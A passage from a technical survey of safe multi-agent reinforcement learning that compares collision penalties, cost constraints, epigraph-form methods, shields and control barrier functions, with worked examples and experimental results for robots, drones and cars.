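$$\max_{\Delta}\ g_i^\top \Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_i + b_i^\top \Delta \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H_i\, \Delta \le \delta.$$

The vectors $g_i$ and $b_i$ are the gradients of return and cost, and $c_i$ is the estimated cost minus the budget. The last condition keeps the new policy close to the old one, where the linear estimates of return and cost are still accurate. Its matrix $H_i$ measures how much a change in the parameters alters the agent's choice of actions. If the estimated cost is 0.03 and the budget is 0.01, then $c_i = 0.02$, and the update must lower the estimated cost by at least 0.02. When no update within the last condition's limit can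 do that, MACPO drops the reward objective for that turn and only reduces the cost.

A multiplier still weighs cost against return inside this problem, but the algorithm solves for it again at every update instead of carrying it over. For an idealised version of the procedure, Gu and colleagues prove that the return never falls from one iteration to the next and that the expected cost satisfies the constraints at every iteration. This guarantee is stronger than the Lagrangian method's, because that method's early policies may be far over budget. But *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a later method for safe multi-agent learning, notes that the implemented algorithm, unlike the idealised one, estimates costs from samples, approximates them locally and tries only finitely many step lengths. The implemented updates therefore do not guarantee that every run satisfies the constraint.

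Gu and colleagues tested MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to the standard algorithm MAPPO, on two sets of simulated robot tasks. Both were much safer than IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO, which have no mechanism for a cost limit, and earned comparable reward. These results support adding a constraint to a method that has none, but Gu and colleagues did not compare a constraint with a well-chosen penalty.

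### What a limit on the average allows

Tabas and colleagues write that a CMDP budget guarantees safety "only in expectation", since individual collisions remain possible, and show that a common choice of cost weakens this guarantee further. Many algorithms use a cost function $C$ that is positive in unsafe states and negative in safe ones, so a wide margin at one moment can offset a violation at another. For example, let $C$ be half a metre minus the gap between two robots, so that it equals 0.5 when they touch and −1.5 when they are two metres apart. If the robots touch for three quarters of the discounted time and are two metres apart for the rest, the average of $C$ is exactly zero, which satisfies the constraint $\mathbb{E}[C] \le 0$.

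Tabas and colleagues propose two changes to the cost. The first replaces $C$ with an indicator that is 1 during a violation and 0 otherwise, with a budget $\delta$. Safe moments can then no longer cancel unsafe ones, and the algorithm enforces a chance constraint, which limits the probability of a violation. But this is the probability at a moment drawn at random from discounted time, not over a whole run. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first step has a weight of 0.01 and later steps have less, so a policy that collides for one step in every run still satisfies $\delta = 0.01$.

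The second change limits severity using the conditional value at risk, the average of $C$ over the worst fraction $1-\beta$ of discounted time. If the expected amount by which $C$ exceeds a tolerance $a$ is at most $\delta$, this average is at most $a + \delta/(1-\beta)$. For example, if $C$ is the depth of overlap in metres, with $a = 0$, $\delta = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.99$, the average overlap in the worst 1 per cent of moments is at most 10 centimetres. Compared with a plain collision count, this better addresses the complaint that scrapes and serious crashes receive the same penalty, but it still allows both.

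### Zero budgets

A designer who wants no collisions can set the budget $d$ to zero. If the cost is never negative, its expected sum can be zero only if collisions have probability zero. Discounting then no longer matters, because any collision with positive probability and positive weight would push the expected sum above zero.

Setting $d = 0$ causes a problem because the multiplier can then never decrease. The update becomes $\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha J_c$, and $J_c$ cannot be negative. With the measured costs from the earlier calculation (0.05, 0.03 and 0.01), $\lambda$ now rises from 1 to 3.5, 5 and then 5.5. If the agents then stop colliding, it stays at 5.5. If exploration still causes one collision per thousand episodes, every update adds another 0.05, or 50 over a thousand updates.

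*Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So et al., 2025) explains why this destabilises training. The collision term in the policy's gradient grows in proportion to $\lambda$, so late in training a single unlucky batch can change the policy drastically. A high penalty therefore harms a policy that is still learning, even though it would not harm an exactly optimal one under the conditions of Massiani and colleagues. Paternain and colleagues' theorem also does not apply to a zero budget, because it requires a policy whose cost is strictly below the budget, and no cost can be below zero. Some finite penalty may still suffice, but the theorem no longer guarantees that one exists.

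Updating $\lambda$ too slowly defeats the purpose of searching for a weight. Zhang and colleagues found that the official code for MAPPO-Lagrangian changes $\lambda$ with a step size of $10^{-7}$, so the starting value largely determines the weight throughout training. At that rate, a measured cost of 1 at each of 100,000 updates would raise $\lambda$ by only 0.01, so an experiment with those settings in effect tests a fixed penalty.

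### The epigraph form

Zhang and colleagues replace the budget with a condition on every state. They describe the task by a cost $J$ to minimise, such as the distance left to the goals, and safety by a function $h$ that is positive whenever any agent is in violation. The policy has to keep $h \le 0$ at every step. Their method, Def-MARL, solves this problem without a multiplier by introducing a number $z$, an upper limit on the task cost:

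$$\min_z\ z \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_\pi \max\{\,h(\pi),\ J(\pi) - z\,\} \le 0.$$

Here $h(\pi)$ is the worst value of $h over the whole run and all agents. For a fixed $z$, the inner problem is to find the policy that minimizes the larger of $h(\pi)$ and the task cost minus $z$. The outer problem is to find the smallest $z$ for which some policy makes both zero or less.

Suppose the robots at the doorway can drive on at a task cost of 5, with an overlap of 0.2 metres, or wait at a task cost of 8, with 0.3 metres to spare. At $z = 6$, driving on scores $\max\{0.2, -1\} = 0.2$ and waiting scores $\max\{-0.3, 2\} = 2$. The inner problem picks driving on, but its score is above zero, so 6 is too low. At $z = 8$, driving on still scores 0.2 and waiting scores 0. This is the smallest $z$ at which either score reaches zero, so the solution is to wait. The method can never choose driving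 on at an acceptable $z$, because a low task cost cannot compensate for an overlap. A large $z$ also does not inflate the gradient, because the method subtracts $z$ rather than multiplying by it.

Def-MARL trains one policy for a range of limits by giving $z$ to the agents as an input. During a run, the cost incurred so far is subtracted from $z$, leaving the limit for the rest of the run. During execution, each agent searches for the smallest $z$ at which its own critic predicts no violation. Zhang and colleagues prove that the team obtains the right limit if connected agents exchange these values and adopt the largest. Their main experiments omit this exchange, which made little difference to the results, but the theorem does not cover the policy as executed.

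### How the epigraph methods compare

Zhang and colleagues compared Def-MARL with fixed penalties and with MAPPO-Lagrangian on eight simulated tasks. In two, several agents control the joints of a running robot behind a moving wall. In the other six, three disc-shaped agents move on a plane. The safety rate is the share of agents that commit no violation during a run.

| Task | What the three agents must do | Def-MARL safety rate | Task cost |
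|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Each reach an assigned goal | 97.9% | 0.196 |
| Spread | Cover all goals, without assignment | 99.0% | 0.162 |
| Formation | Space themselves evenly round a circle | 98.3% | 0.123 |
| Line | Space themselves evenly between two landmarks | 98.6% | 0.117 |
| Corridor | Pass a narrow gap and cover the goals | 97.9% | 0.247 |
| ConnectSpread | Cover goals beyond a large obstacle and stay in contact | 97.9% | 0.324 |

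The baselines traded safety against task cost, a trade-off that Def-MARL mostly avoided. The smallest penalty weight, 0.02, and a multiplier starting at 1 generally gave low task costs but frequent violations. The largest weight, 0.5, and a multiplier starting at 5 were about as safe as Def-MARL but had much higher task costs. No single setting of either method worked well everywhere, while Def-MARL used the same settings throughout. The paper gives the baselines' results only in plots. When Zhang and colleagues raised the multiplier's step size to 0.003 to make it change more during training, training became unstable. In another test, on Target, they updated the multiplier using the worst value of $h$, which can be negative, so $\lambda$ could fall. It still kept rising, which suggests that the sign of the cost is not the only problem.

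In Corridor, the weakly penalised agents left one agent behind, and the heavily penalised ones ignored the goals. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the penalty changing which policy is best, but the learning process is a more likely cause. Agents that explore at random will often collide in a narrow gap and may learn to keep away from it. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is hard to accept in full because a team that crosses safely and covers every goal incurs no penalty at any weight, so a perfect optimiser would never prefer staying behind.

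Def-MARL's formulation allows no violations, but its trained policies still produce some. A safety rate of 97.9 per cent corresponds to 6 unsafe agents out of 288 in 96 test runs, so between two and six of those runs contained a violation. Zhang and colleagues also trained a policy with eight agents and ran it with 512 at the same density. Its safety rate was 99.5 per cent, so two or three agents still violated the constraints in an average run. On Line, adding a safety margin to each agent's search for $z$ raised the safety rate from 93.4 per cent to 100 per cent at the largest margin, but also raised the task cost from 0.102 to 0.127. Zhang and colleagues state that the theoretical guarantee requires the optimal policy and value function, and that their framework leaves out noise, disturbances and communication delays.

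In hardware tests, three small drones using Def-MARL passed through a corridor and covered their goals from all 16 starting positions, and seven drones did so from all nine of theirs. The tests compared Def-MARL with model predictive control, which repeatedly plans ahead using a known model of the drones. When given assigned goals, model predictive control succeeded in 87.5 per cent of runs with a central planner and 62.5 per cent without one. Zhang and colleagues flew no drones trained with penalties or multipliers, so the hardware results do not show whether constraints work better than penalties.

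*Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to agents that act at irregular intervals in continuous time. It trains the critic partly by how well it satisfies the differential equation that the true value function obeys. A collision penalty makes this training difficult because the value drops abruptly where a collision becomes unavoidable, and neural networks fit such jumps badly. The epigraph form makes the value continuous. The paper's method, EPI, computes $z$ during training from the critic's predictions, so the finished policy needs neither $z$ as an input nor a search for it. Def-MARL instead draws $z$ at random during training and searches for it at every step of a run.

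Wang and colleagues tested EPI with two or three agents on particle tasks and with two to eight agents controlling the joints of simulated running robots. They count an episode as a violation if any step is unsafe, which is stricter than measuring the share of unsafe agents. In their plots, EPI has nearly the lowest task cost and violation rate in every scenario, ahead of MACPO, two Lagrangian methods and an epigraph baseline modelled on Def-MARL. MACPO strongly suppressed violations but overestimated the space around obstacles, and its agents often retreated into corners in the Formation task. All the baselines were designed for discrete time and adapted for these tests, so the Def-MARL variant's weak performance does not contradict the earlier results.

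There is less evidence against penalties in particular. Wang and colleagues replaced the epigraph form with a penalty only in a small system of two masses on springs, where one mass must not overtake the other. The actions became unstable, and the critic's values were so far off that they had to be divided by 20 to fit on the same axis. Strong random disturbances also made EPI's own policies unstable, and some failed.

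### Choosing the multiplier after training

*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) presents CG-CMARL, a method that leaves the final choice of the weight $\lambda$ until after training. For each pair of agents, one network estimates the future task reward $Q_{\text{prim}}$ and the future constraint reward $Q_{\text{cost}}$ of every combination of actions. $Q_{\text{cost}}$ is negative when collisions lie ahead. The agents then exchange messages to find the joint action with the highest total of $Q_{\text{prim}} + \lambda Q_{\text{cost}}$ over all pairs. In the paper's example, one action has estimates of 10 and −5 and another has 9 and −1, so the agents prefer the first when $\lambda$ is below 0.25 and the second when it is above. An operator can therefore test many weights on one trained model and use the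 measured results to choose a balance between task reward and collisions.

During training, each agent adjusts its own multiplier and the team uses the average. The experiments set the collision threshold to zero, so these multipliers can only rise until they reach a cap, and no policy can meet the strict-feasibility condition in the paper's own theorems. Those theorems also apply Paternain and colleagues' result to a team of independently acting agents, a case the result does not cover. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence guarantees do not strictly apply to the policy the agents carry out, because $Q_{\text{cost}}$ predicts collisions for agents that pursue only the task.

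The measured results do not depend on those guarantees. Teams of 3, 4, 6 and 10 agents had to spread out over an equal number of landmarks without colliding. With three agents and $\lambda$ between 0.05 and 1, CG-CMARL covered 70 to 82 per cent of the landmarks at a reported safety of 93 to 99 per cent. The plots measure safety by the average number of overlapping pairs per step, so these percentages are not the share of runs without collisions. At any given level of safety, CG-CMARL with the best settings of $\lambda$ matched or exceeded the coverage of every baseline, including MAPPO-Lagrangian and four methods trained with fixed collision penalties. With ten agents, penalised MAPPO reached similar coverage at some settings, but its results varied much more between evaluation runs.

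Increasing the safety weight $\lambda$ did not always make the agents safer. With $\lambda$ near zero, agents crowded towards the same landmarks, which lowered coverage and caused collisions. With $\lambda$ at 5 or above, the constraint outweighed the task, and the agents' erratic attempts to avoid predicted collisions sometimes caused new ones.

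## The case for shields

Agents trained with a constraint, like those trained with a penalty, still have to learn to avoid collisions, and even Def-MARL's agents learned this imperfectly. Proponents of shields conclude that a learned policy should never be the last safeguard against a crash, so they add a component that isn't learned to check every action.

### Hard rules outside the learner

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) makes this argument for self-driving cars. Suppose a policy causes an accident with probability $p$, an accident carries a penalty of $r$, and every run without an accident returns between −1 and 1. The penalty lowers the expected return by $pr$. If $pr$ is small, a reckless policy that completes more overtaking manoeuvres can have a higher expected return than a safe one. A designer who wants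 at most one accident in a billion runs therefore needs an $r$ far above a billion. In the doorway example, if driving on caused a collision in only one run in a billion, the penalty would have to exceed 3 billion instead of 30. The paper adds that such a rare and large penalty makes the return too variable to learn from, and concludes that hard constraints belong outside the learning framework.

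Their design splits the driving policy into two functions:

$$\pi_\theta = \pi^{(T)} \circ \pi_\theta^{(D)}.$$

The first function, $\pi_\theta^{(D)}$, is a set of neural networks with weights $\theta$ that maps the traffic situation to a set of "Desires". These are a target speed, a lateral position on the road, and a label for each nearby car (give way, take way, or keep an offset). The second function, $\pi^{(T)}$, is an ordinary trajectory planner that turns the Desires into a path. Learning changes only $\theta$, so the planner stays fixed.

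One example is the double merge, where two streams of traffic join from the left and the right and some cars from each side have to cross to the other. A car that fails to merge in time leaves on the wrong road. With seven possible lateral positions and three possible labels for each of five nearby cars, there are $7 \times 3^5 = 1{,}701$ combinations for each target speed. The networks therefore choose in stages. They first decide whether to change lane, then whether to go, stay, or push by aiming at the lane marking. Next they choose whether to speed up or slow down, and finally they label the other cars one at a time.

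The planner considers paths of ten points, a tenth of a second apart, and gives each path a cost for departing from the Desires. If the car reaches the point where two paths cross at step $i$, and the other car reaches it at step $j$, the cost for a "give way" label is

$$\left[\,0.1\,(j-i) + 0.5\,\right]_+,$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. Suppose the other car arrives after 0.4 seconds. Arriving after 0.6 seconds costs 0.3, and arriving after 0.9 seconds, half a second behind the other car, costs nothing. These costs are only preferences. Separately, the planner rejects any path that leaves the road or comes close to another car's predicted position at nearly the same time. It then picks the cheapest path that remains. If the networks ask to take the way where this would cause a crash, the planner chooses another path and accepts the higher cost.

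Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that this split always ensures safety, but they base the claim on the construction and do not prove it as a theorem. The claim depends on correct predictions of the other cars' paths and on there being an acceptable path at every step. Their example constraints do not guarantee that such a path exists. A car at 16 metres per second, the speed they use in their own calculation, needs two seconds to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. A one-second path can therefore be free of collisions and still end where a crash is unavoidable. The constraints apply during training because the planner is part of the policy throughout. The networks first imitated human drivers and then improved in a simulator, where two groups of cars took turns learning for ten rounds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this a demonstration because it relied on proprietary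 software, and they give no collision rate.

Vinod, Safaoui and colleagues (2022) take the same division of labour further in *Safe multi-agent motion planning via filtered reinforcement learning*. They train a policy to steer one drone past fixed obstacles, with no other drones present, and leave avoiding other drones entirely to a central filter. Every tenth of a second, the filter finds the accelerations closest to the policies' outputs that would let all the drones hold them for two seconds without hitting anything. They prove that the drones stay safe provided that such accelerations exist at every step. In simulations from 500 random starting arrangements, such accelerations always existed and no drone collided, although about a fifth of the runs ended in deadlock. In a test with six real drones, the filter kept them apart both with the learned policy and with a simple controller in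 its place, but they reached their targets in 27.1 seconds with the policy and 60 seconds with the controller.

### Building a shield from a model and a rule

Both designs need some assurance that a safe action will still exist at the next step. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) provide it in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* by computing in advance all the states from which the agents can stay safe forever. They describe their work as the first to give this kind of guarantee to agents that learn together.

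The computation starts from a coarse model of the environment, which only has to record what matters for collisions. They suggest that low-resolution satellite images might be enough for rescue robots. The model is too crude to plan with, so the agents still have to learn the details of the terrain. In their running example, a blue and an orange agent share a corridor of six cells, numbered from left to right. Each can move one cell left or right, or stay. An agent earns 10 for reaching either end and loses 1 for a collision. The model records only the distance $d$, the blue agent's cell number minus the orange agent's. With blue in cell 3 and orange in cell 4, $d = -1$.

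The designer then states the safety rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. In its simplest form the rule is

$$\Box\,\neg\,\text{collision},$$

where $\Box$ means "at every step" and $\neg$ means "not". In the corridor, a collision means either that both agents are in the same cell, so that $d = 0$, or that two neighbours take actions that bring them into contact. At $d = -1$ there are nine joint actions, and the rule excludes three of them.

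| | Orange moves left | Orange stays | Orange moves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blue moves left** | Safe, $d = -1$ | Safe, $d = -2$ | Safe, $d = -3$ |
| **Blue stays** | Collision in cell 3 | Safe, $d = -1$ | Safe, $d = -2$ |
| **Blue moves right** | Collision as they swap cells | Collision in cell 4 | Safe, $d = -1$ |

A program translates the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that enters a bad state as soon as a sequence of events breaks the rule. It combines this automaton with the model to form a game between the environment and the agents. At each turn, the environment picks what the agents observe, and the agents respond with a joint action. The environment wins if the game ever reaches a bad state. The winning region $W$ is the set of states from which the agents can avoid bad states forever, whatever the environment does.

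The usual way to find $W$ is to start with all the states that are not bad and remove every state in which some environment move leaves the agents no action that leads to a state in the set. Removing a state can make others fail this test, so the program repeats the step until nothing changes. In the corridor it removes nothing, because two agents in different cells can always stay where they are. If the agents needed two cells to stop, the program would remove states in which they were one cell apart and heading for each other. Thomas and colleagues call such states irrecoverable. An agent trained with their penalty has to discover these states itself, while shield synthesis finds them before learning starts.

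While the agents learn, the shield receives each joint action $a$ before the environment does. In game state $g$, with observation $\ell$, its output is

$$\lambda(g,\ell,a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a \text{ leads to a state in } W,\\ \bar a & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\bar a$ leads to a state in $W$ and changes the actions of as few agents as possible. If blue stays in cell 3 and orange tries to move left into it, the shield makes orange stay. The correction also works when the agents are further apart. With blue in cell 2 and orange in cell 4, the rule lists no dangerous pair of actions, but moving towards each other would put both in cell 3. That state is outside $W$, so the shield holds one of them back.

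Correcting fewer agents can require a larger change to one agent's action. If blue and orange are neighbours and try to swap cells, holding back only one of them still leads to a collision, and holding back both changes two actions. By the criterion of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, the shield should instead reverse one agent's move, so that both go left or both go right.

Each agent whose action the shield changes also loses a fixed amount of reward, 1 in this example. Shielding therefore still uses a penalty, but applies it when an agent proposes an unsafe action rather than when it crashes, so the agent can learn what is dangerous without having an accident.

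ElSayed-Aly and colleagues prove that no sequence of shielded actions breaks the rule. The shield allows only actions that lead to states in $W$. Every state in $W$ obeys the rule and has at least one action that the shield allows. The proof does not depend on how the agents choose their actions, so it covers random exploration in the first training episode as well as the finished policy. This meets the strongest definition of "safe" in the first section's table, which is no collision in any run that the model allows. They do not prove that the agents will learn to do their task well. They leave that to experiments, since multi-agent learning has few convergence guarantees even without a shield.

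The model can leave out many details, but it has to include every way the agents can collide. A model that tracked only the distance between the agents would miss one case. Suppose orange is in cell 6, at the end of the corridor, and tries to move right while blue follows from cell 5. In the model the distance stays the same, but if an agent that pushes against the end of the corridor stays in place, the two collide. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that shields typically assume the designer knows the dynamics relevant to safety, which is seldom true in practice.

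### One shield for everyone or many local ones

A centralised shield checks the joint action of all the agents, and the size of the game grows exponentially with the number of agents. On a map of 30 cells with five actions per agent, two agents have 900 joint positions and 25 joint actions, while four agents have 810,000 joint positions and 625 joint actions. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a centralised shield for more than two agents on their grid maps.

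Their alternative, factored shielding, divides the space into regions and gives each region its own shield. In the corridor, one shield covers cells 1 to 3 and another covers cells 4 to 6. To cross the border, an agent must request to leave one shield and join the other, and it can move only if both shields approve. Suppose orange tries to move from cell 4 to cell 3 while blue stays in cell 3. The left shield rejects the request, so orange stays in cell 4 even if the right shield has approved its departure. The right shield must account for this possibility, and it cannot let a third agent into cell 4 until orange has left. With these precautions, the local shields together give the same guarantee as a central one, but they make agents wait.

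*Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) shows how the waiting arises when two agents travel in single file. The rear agent could safely move into the cell the front agent is leaving. But if the front agent is crossing a border, the shield behind it has no information about whether it will get across, so that shield stops the rear agent. In the paper's method, each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states the agent can reach in the next $k$ steps. Shields merge when agents come close and split when they part. On four-agent grid maps, this removed the border delays without causing collisions.

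The proof relies on the unstated condition that the agents can still avoid a collision when the next shield takes over. Solving the game for $k$ steps shows only that they can avoid one during those steps. If the agents have momentum, $k$ must be large enough to give them time to brake. Otherwise, the shield may approve a state from which a crash is certain just beyond its horizon.

Local shields can also rule out the best safe behaviour. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a small example that fits the doorway. Each of two agents chooses 1 (go) or 0 (wait), and only the joint action $(1,1)$ is unsafe. The team gets the most reward from $(1,0)$, where the first agent goes and the second waits. A central shield permits $(1,0)$, but if each agent has its own shield that permits only actions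 that are safe whatever the other agent does, neither may go, which leaves only $(0,0)$.

Adalat and colleagues' remedy is a contract, which is a set of promises, one for each agent, that together imply the safety rule. If the second agent's shield always makes that agent wait, the first agent's shield can let the first agent go. A program checks the whole set before learning starts, so no agent relies on a promise that another's shield might break. During learning, a selection procedure tries the contracts that passed and gradually favours those that bring the team more reward. The proof covers training and deployment, and the agents need no central controller at run time. The agents can reach the best safe deterministic policy only if the list of contracts includes one that permits it.

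### What the shields changed in experiments

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues first tested two agents on four grid maps. An agent lost 1 point per move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for hitting the other agent, and earned 100 points for reaching its target. The agents used CQ-learning, in which they act independently except where they have detected conflicts. The results are averages over ten training runs, each followed by ten evaluation episodes.

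| Map | Fewest possible steps | No shield: steps, reward, collisions | Centralised shield: steps, reward, collisions | Factored shields: steps, reward, collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 8.66, 89.53, 0.40 | 7.03, 93.85, 0 | 7.31, 93.74, 0 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 10.96, 88.96, 0.20 | 12.08, 88.44, 0 | 13.20, 84.88, 0 |
| MIT | 18 | 42.93, 30.38, 0.90 | 28.38, 73.94, 0 | 29.96, 37.96, 0 |
| SUNY | 10 | 13.97, 84.78, 0.30 | 11.97, 88.44, 0 | 14.02, 83.77, 0 |

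The collision figures are probably totals over the ten evaluation episodes. Agents that learned entirely independently had 72.6 collisions on the SUNY map but took only 34.8 steps per episode, so a per-episode figure would mean more than two collisions per step. If the figures are totals, CQ-learning without a shield averaged between 0.02 and 0.09 collisions per episode. Random actions may have caused some of these, because the agents still chose 5 per cent of their evaluation actions at random. A shield also blocks unsafe random actions, so the comparison is a fair test of the whole system but may make the unshielded policies look somewhat less safe than they are.

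The centralised shield raised the reward on three maps and lowered it slightly on Pentagon. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that removing unsafe actions can make learning more stable. Agents with factored shields earned less reward than those with the centralised shield on every map, and much less on MIT, although they took only 1.6 more steps there. The independent learners had their best results on MIT, with 20.84 steps, a reward of 77.33 and no collisions. So a penalty can be enough on a particular map, but the same algorithm with the same penalty performed very badly on SUNY. In a further experiment on these maps, larger penalties did not reliably eliminate collisions.

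The second set of tests used four particles on a plane and MADDPG, an actor-critic algorithm with centralised training. The agents lost more reward the further they were from their targets and lost 1 for any collision. Over 20,000 training episodes, unshielded agents had about 207 collisions on the Cross task and 14,419 on the Antipodal task, or roughly 0.01 and 0.72 per episode. Agents with factored shields had no collisions on either task.

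On Cross, the shielded and unshielded agents earned similar rewards. On Antipodal, the unshielded agents earned more, even with collision penalties deducted. The size of the penalty could explain this. An agent that waits ten steps at a distance of 0.5 from its target loses 5, while one that drives through another agent loses 1, so colliding gives a higher reward than waiting. Delays at the borders between shields could also have contributed. The experiment cannot separate the two causes, because a centralised shield was not feasible for four agents. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues write that shields do not compromise the quality of the learned policies, which fits the results on most of the grid maps better than those on Antipodal.

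### Braking as a backup

Solving a game in advance is practical only when it has few states. *MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) instead checks one state at a time while the robots move. The method needs a backup policy, which in the paper's experiments is to brake as hard as possible. A state is stable if every robot is at rest and clear of the other robots and all obstacles. A state is recoverable if the backup policy leads from it to a stable state without a collision.

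At each step, the algorithm simulates the robots taking their learned actions once and then all braking. If they all stop safely in the simulation, they take the learned actions. In the experiments, the top speed is 3, the maximum deceleration is 1 and a step lasts 0.025 units of time. Stopping from top speed therefore takes 120 steps, which is the length of the simulation.

If the check fails, MAMPS brakes only the robots that the simulation shows to be in danger, then runs the check again. Braking every robot would be simpler, but one robot near an obstacle would then stop the whole team. In the paper's example, the middle of three robots brakes because it is about to hit an obstacle. The robot to its right would now run into it, so that robot brakes too after the second check. The third check passes, and the robot on the left keeps its learned action. Trying every combination of learned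 and backup actions would take up to 1,024 checks for ten robots, while this procedure needs at most 11. It may miss a combination that would let more robots continue. If it finds nothing better, all the robots brake.

Zhang, Bastani and Kumar prove that robots that start from a stable state never collide, however bad the learned policy is. From a recoverable state, having every robot brake leads to another recoverable state. The algorithm carries out any other combination of actions only after checking that it also leads to a recoverable state. Every state is therefore recoverable, however long the run. The proof requires a correct model without randomness and a central computer with access to the state and policy of every robot.

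In their experiments, Zhang, Bastani and Kumar used the shield only after training. The robots learned in simulation with a collision penalty and no shield. The theorem would also cover robots that are still learning, as long as the algorithm checked the actions they took, including random ones, but the researchers did not test this.

The MAMPS experiments used 500 episodes for each combination of three or four robots with three or four obstacles. With four robots and four obstacles, fewer than half of the robots got through an episode safely without a shield, despite the penalty in training. With the MAMPS shield, all of them did in every episode. However, fewer robots reached their goals with the shield. The loss was small with three robots and large with four, probably because more encounters led to more braking. The comparison overstates this loss, since an unshielded robot that hit something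 and then reached its goal still counted as a success. Making every robot brake whenever one was in danger was just as safe, but often only about a tenth as many robots reached their goals.

### Barrier functions

Engineers can sometimes describe the safe states by a formula instead of a game or a simulation. A control barrier function $h(x)$ assigns a number to every state $x$, zero or more if the state is safe and negative if it is not. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the condition for robots that act in discrete steps:

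$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(x_t), \qquad 0 < \eta \le 1.$$

In one step, $h$ may fall by at most a fraction $\eta$ of its current value. If $h = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.2$, the next value must be at least 0.4, and the one after that at least 0.32. The lower limit shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative, so a system that starts in the safe set stays there. A small $\eta$ makes the robots slow down early. With $\eta = 1$, the condition requires only that the next state be safe.

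A filter enforces the condition by choosing the action closest to the learned policy's output among those that satisfy it. Suppose $h$ is the distance between two robots minus the required safety distance, in metres, and a step lasts 0.1 seconds. If $h = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.2$, $h$ may shrink by 0.1 metres in the next step, which allows a closing speed of 1 metre per second. If the policy would drive each robot towards the other at 0.75 metres per second, their closing speed would be 1.5 metres per second. The smallest correction, measured by the sum of the squared changes, slows each robot to 0.5 metres per second. This filter therefore corrects both robots, whereas the shield of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues corrects as few as possible.

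The example works because these robots can change speed instantly. Real robots usually control their acceleration, so the gap alone is not a barrier function for them, because a barrier function requires every safe state to have an available action that satisfies the condition. If two robots are 0.5 metres from the safety distance and closing at 3 metres per second, they cover 0.3 metres in the next step. To satisfy the condition, they would have to reduce their closing speed by 2 metres per second within a tenth of a second.

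The barrier function then has to take speed into account. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Decentralized Multiple Control Barrier Functions*, use

$$h = \sqrt{2a\,(D - d_s)} - v,$$

where $D$ is the distance between two agents, $d_s$ the safety distance, $v$ their closing speed and $a$ the greatest deceleration they can achieve between them. The square root is the highest closing speed from which they can still stop in time. In the experiments of Cai and colleagues, each agent can brake at 1 and $d_s$ is 0.075. At a distance of 0.325, two agents that both brake may approach each other at up to 1. Towards a fixed obstacle at the same distance, where only the agent itself can brake, the limit is about 0.71. The higher limit is safe only if the other agent really does its part.

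Each agent runs its own filter on what it knows about its neighbours. The filter acts after exploration noise is added, in both training and deployment. Cai and colleagues use a continuous-time version of the barrier condition and prove that a pair of agents stays in the safe set if their accelerations always satisfy the condition and remain within their physical limits. The theorem does not establish that one acceleration can satisfy the conditions for several neighbours at once. *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (2021) has a similar result for whole teams, in which local information is enough to keep every agent safe if each one satisfies its own barrier conditions.

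Xiao and colleagues compared their shields with the barrier functions of Cai and colleagues and with a collision penalty, using MADDPG in each case. On a task where agents spread out over targets, the penalised agents averaged 1.3 collisions per test run with 4 agents, 10.0 with 8 and 38.2 with 12, while the shields and the barrier functions prevented all collisions. With 4 agents, the rewards were nearly equal, at −77 for the shields and −75 for the barrier functions. With 12, the shields earned −129 and the barrier functions −138, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign that the shields interfere less. This is weak evidence, because the difference is about as large as the spread they report for each method. The comparison with the penalty is much clearer, although it does not show how a larger penalty would have performed.

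Barrier methods also differ in when the filter is active. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) keeps it on throughout learning, while the algorithm is still estimating the unknown part of the dynamics, so it guarantees safety during learning only with high probability. *CBF-RL* (2025) trains with a filter and a reward that depends on how safe the proposed action was, then deploys the policy without the filter. This saves computation on the robot, but the barrier condition no longer restricts the robot's actions, so safety again depends on how well the robot has learned.

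## Whether learning can find a safe policy from a rare, large penalty

The threshold theorems show that a large enough penalty makes the best policy safe, but not that a learning algorithm will find it. Whether it will is most doubtful when collisions are rare, because the penalty then has to be very large and the learner hardly ever experiences it.

### The break-even penalty

In the overtaking example of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a run without an accident returns between −1 and 1, and an accident returns $-r$. Suppose a defensive policy never crashes and averages 0.5. A reckless policy completes more overtaking manoeuvres and averages 0.6 in its accident-free runs, but it crashes with probability $p$. The defensive policy has the higher expected return only if

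$$(1-p)\cdot 0.6 - pr < 0.5, \qquad\text{or roughly}\qquad r > \frac{0.1}{p}.$$

If the reckless policy crashes once in 10,000 runs, the break-even penalty is about 1,000. The designer seldom knows how much recklessness increases the return, but the gain cannot exceed 2 because accident-free returns range from −1 to 1. A penalty of $2/p$, here 20,000, is therefore always enough against a policy that crashes this often. A cautious designer might choose 100,000.

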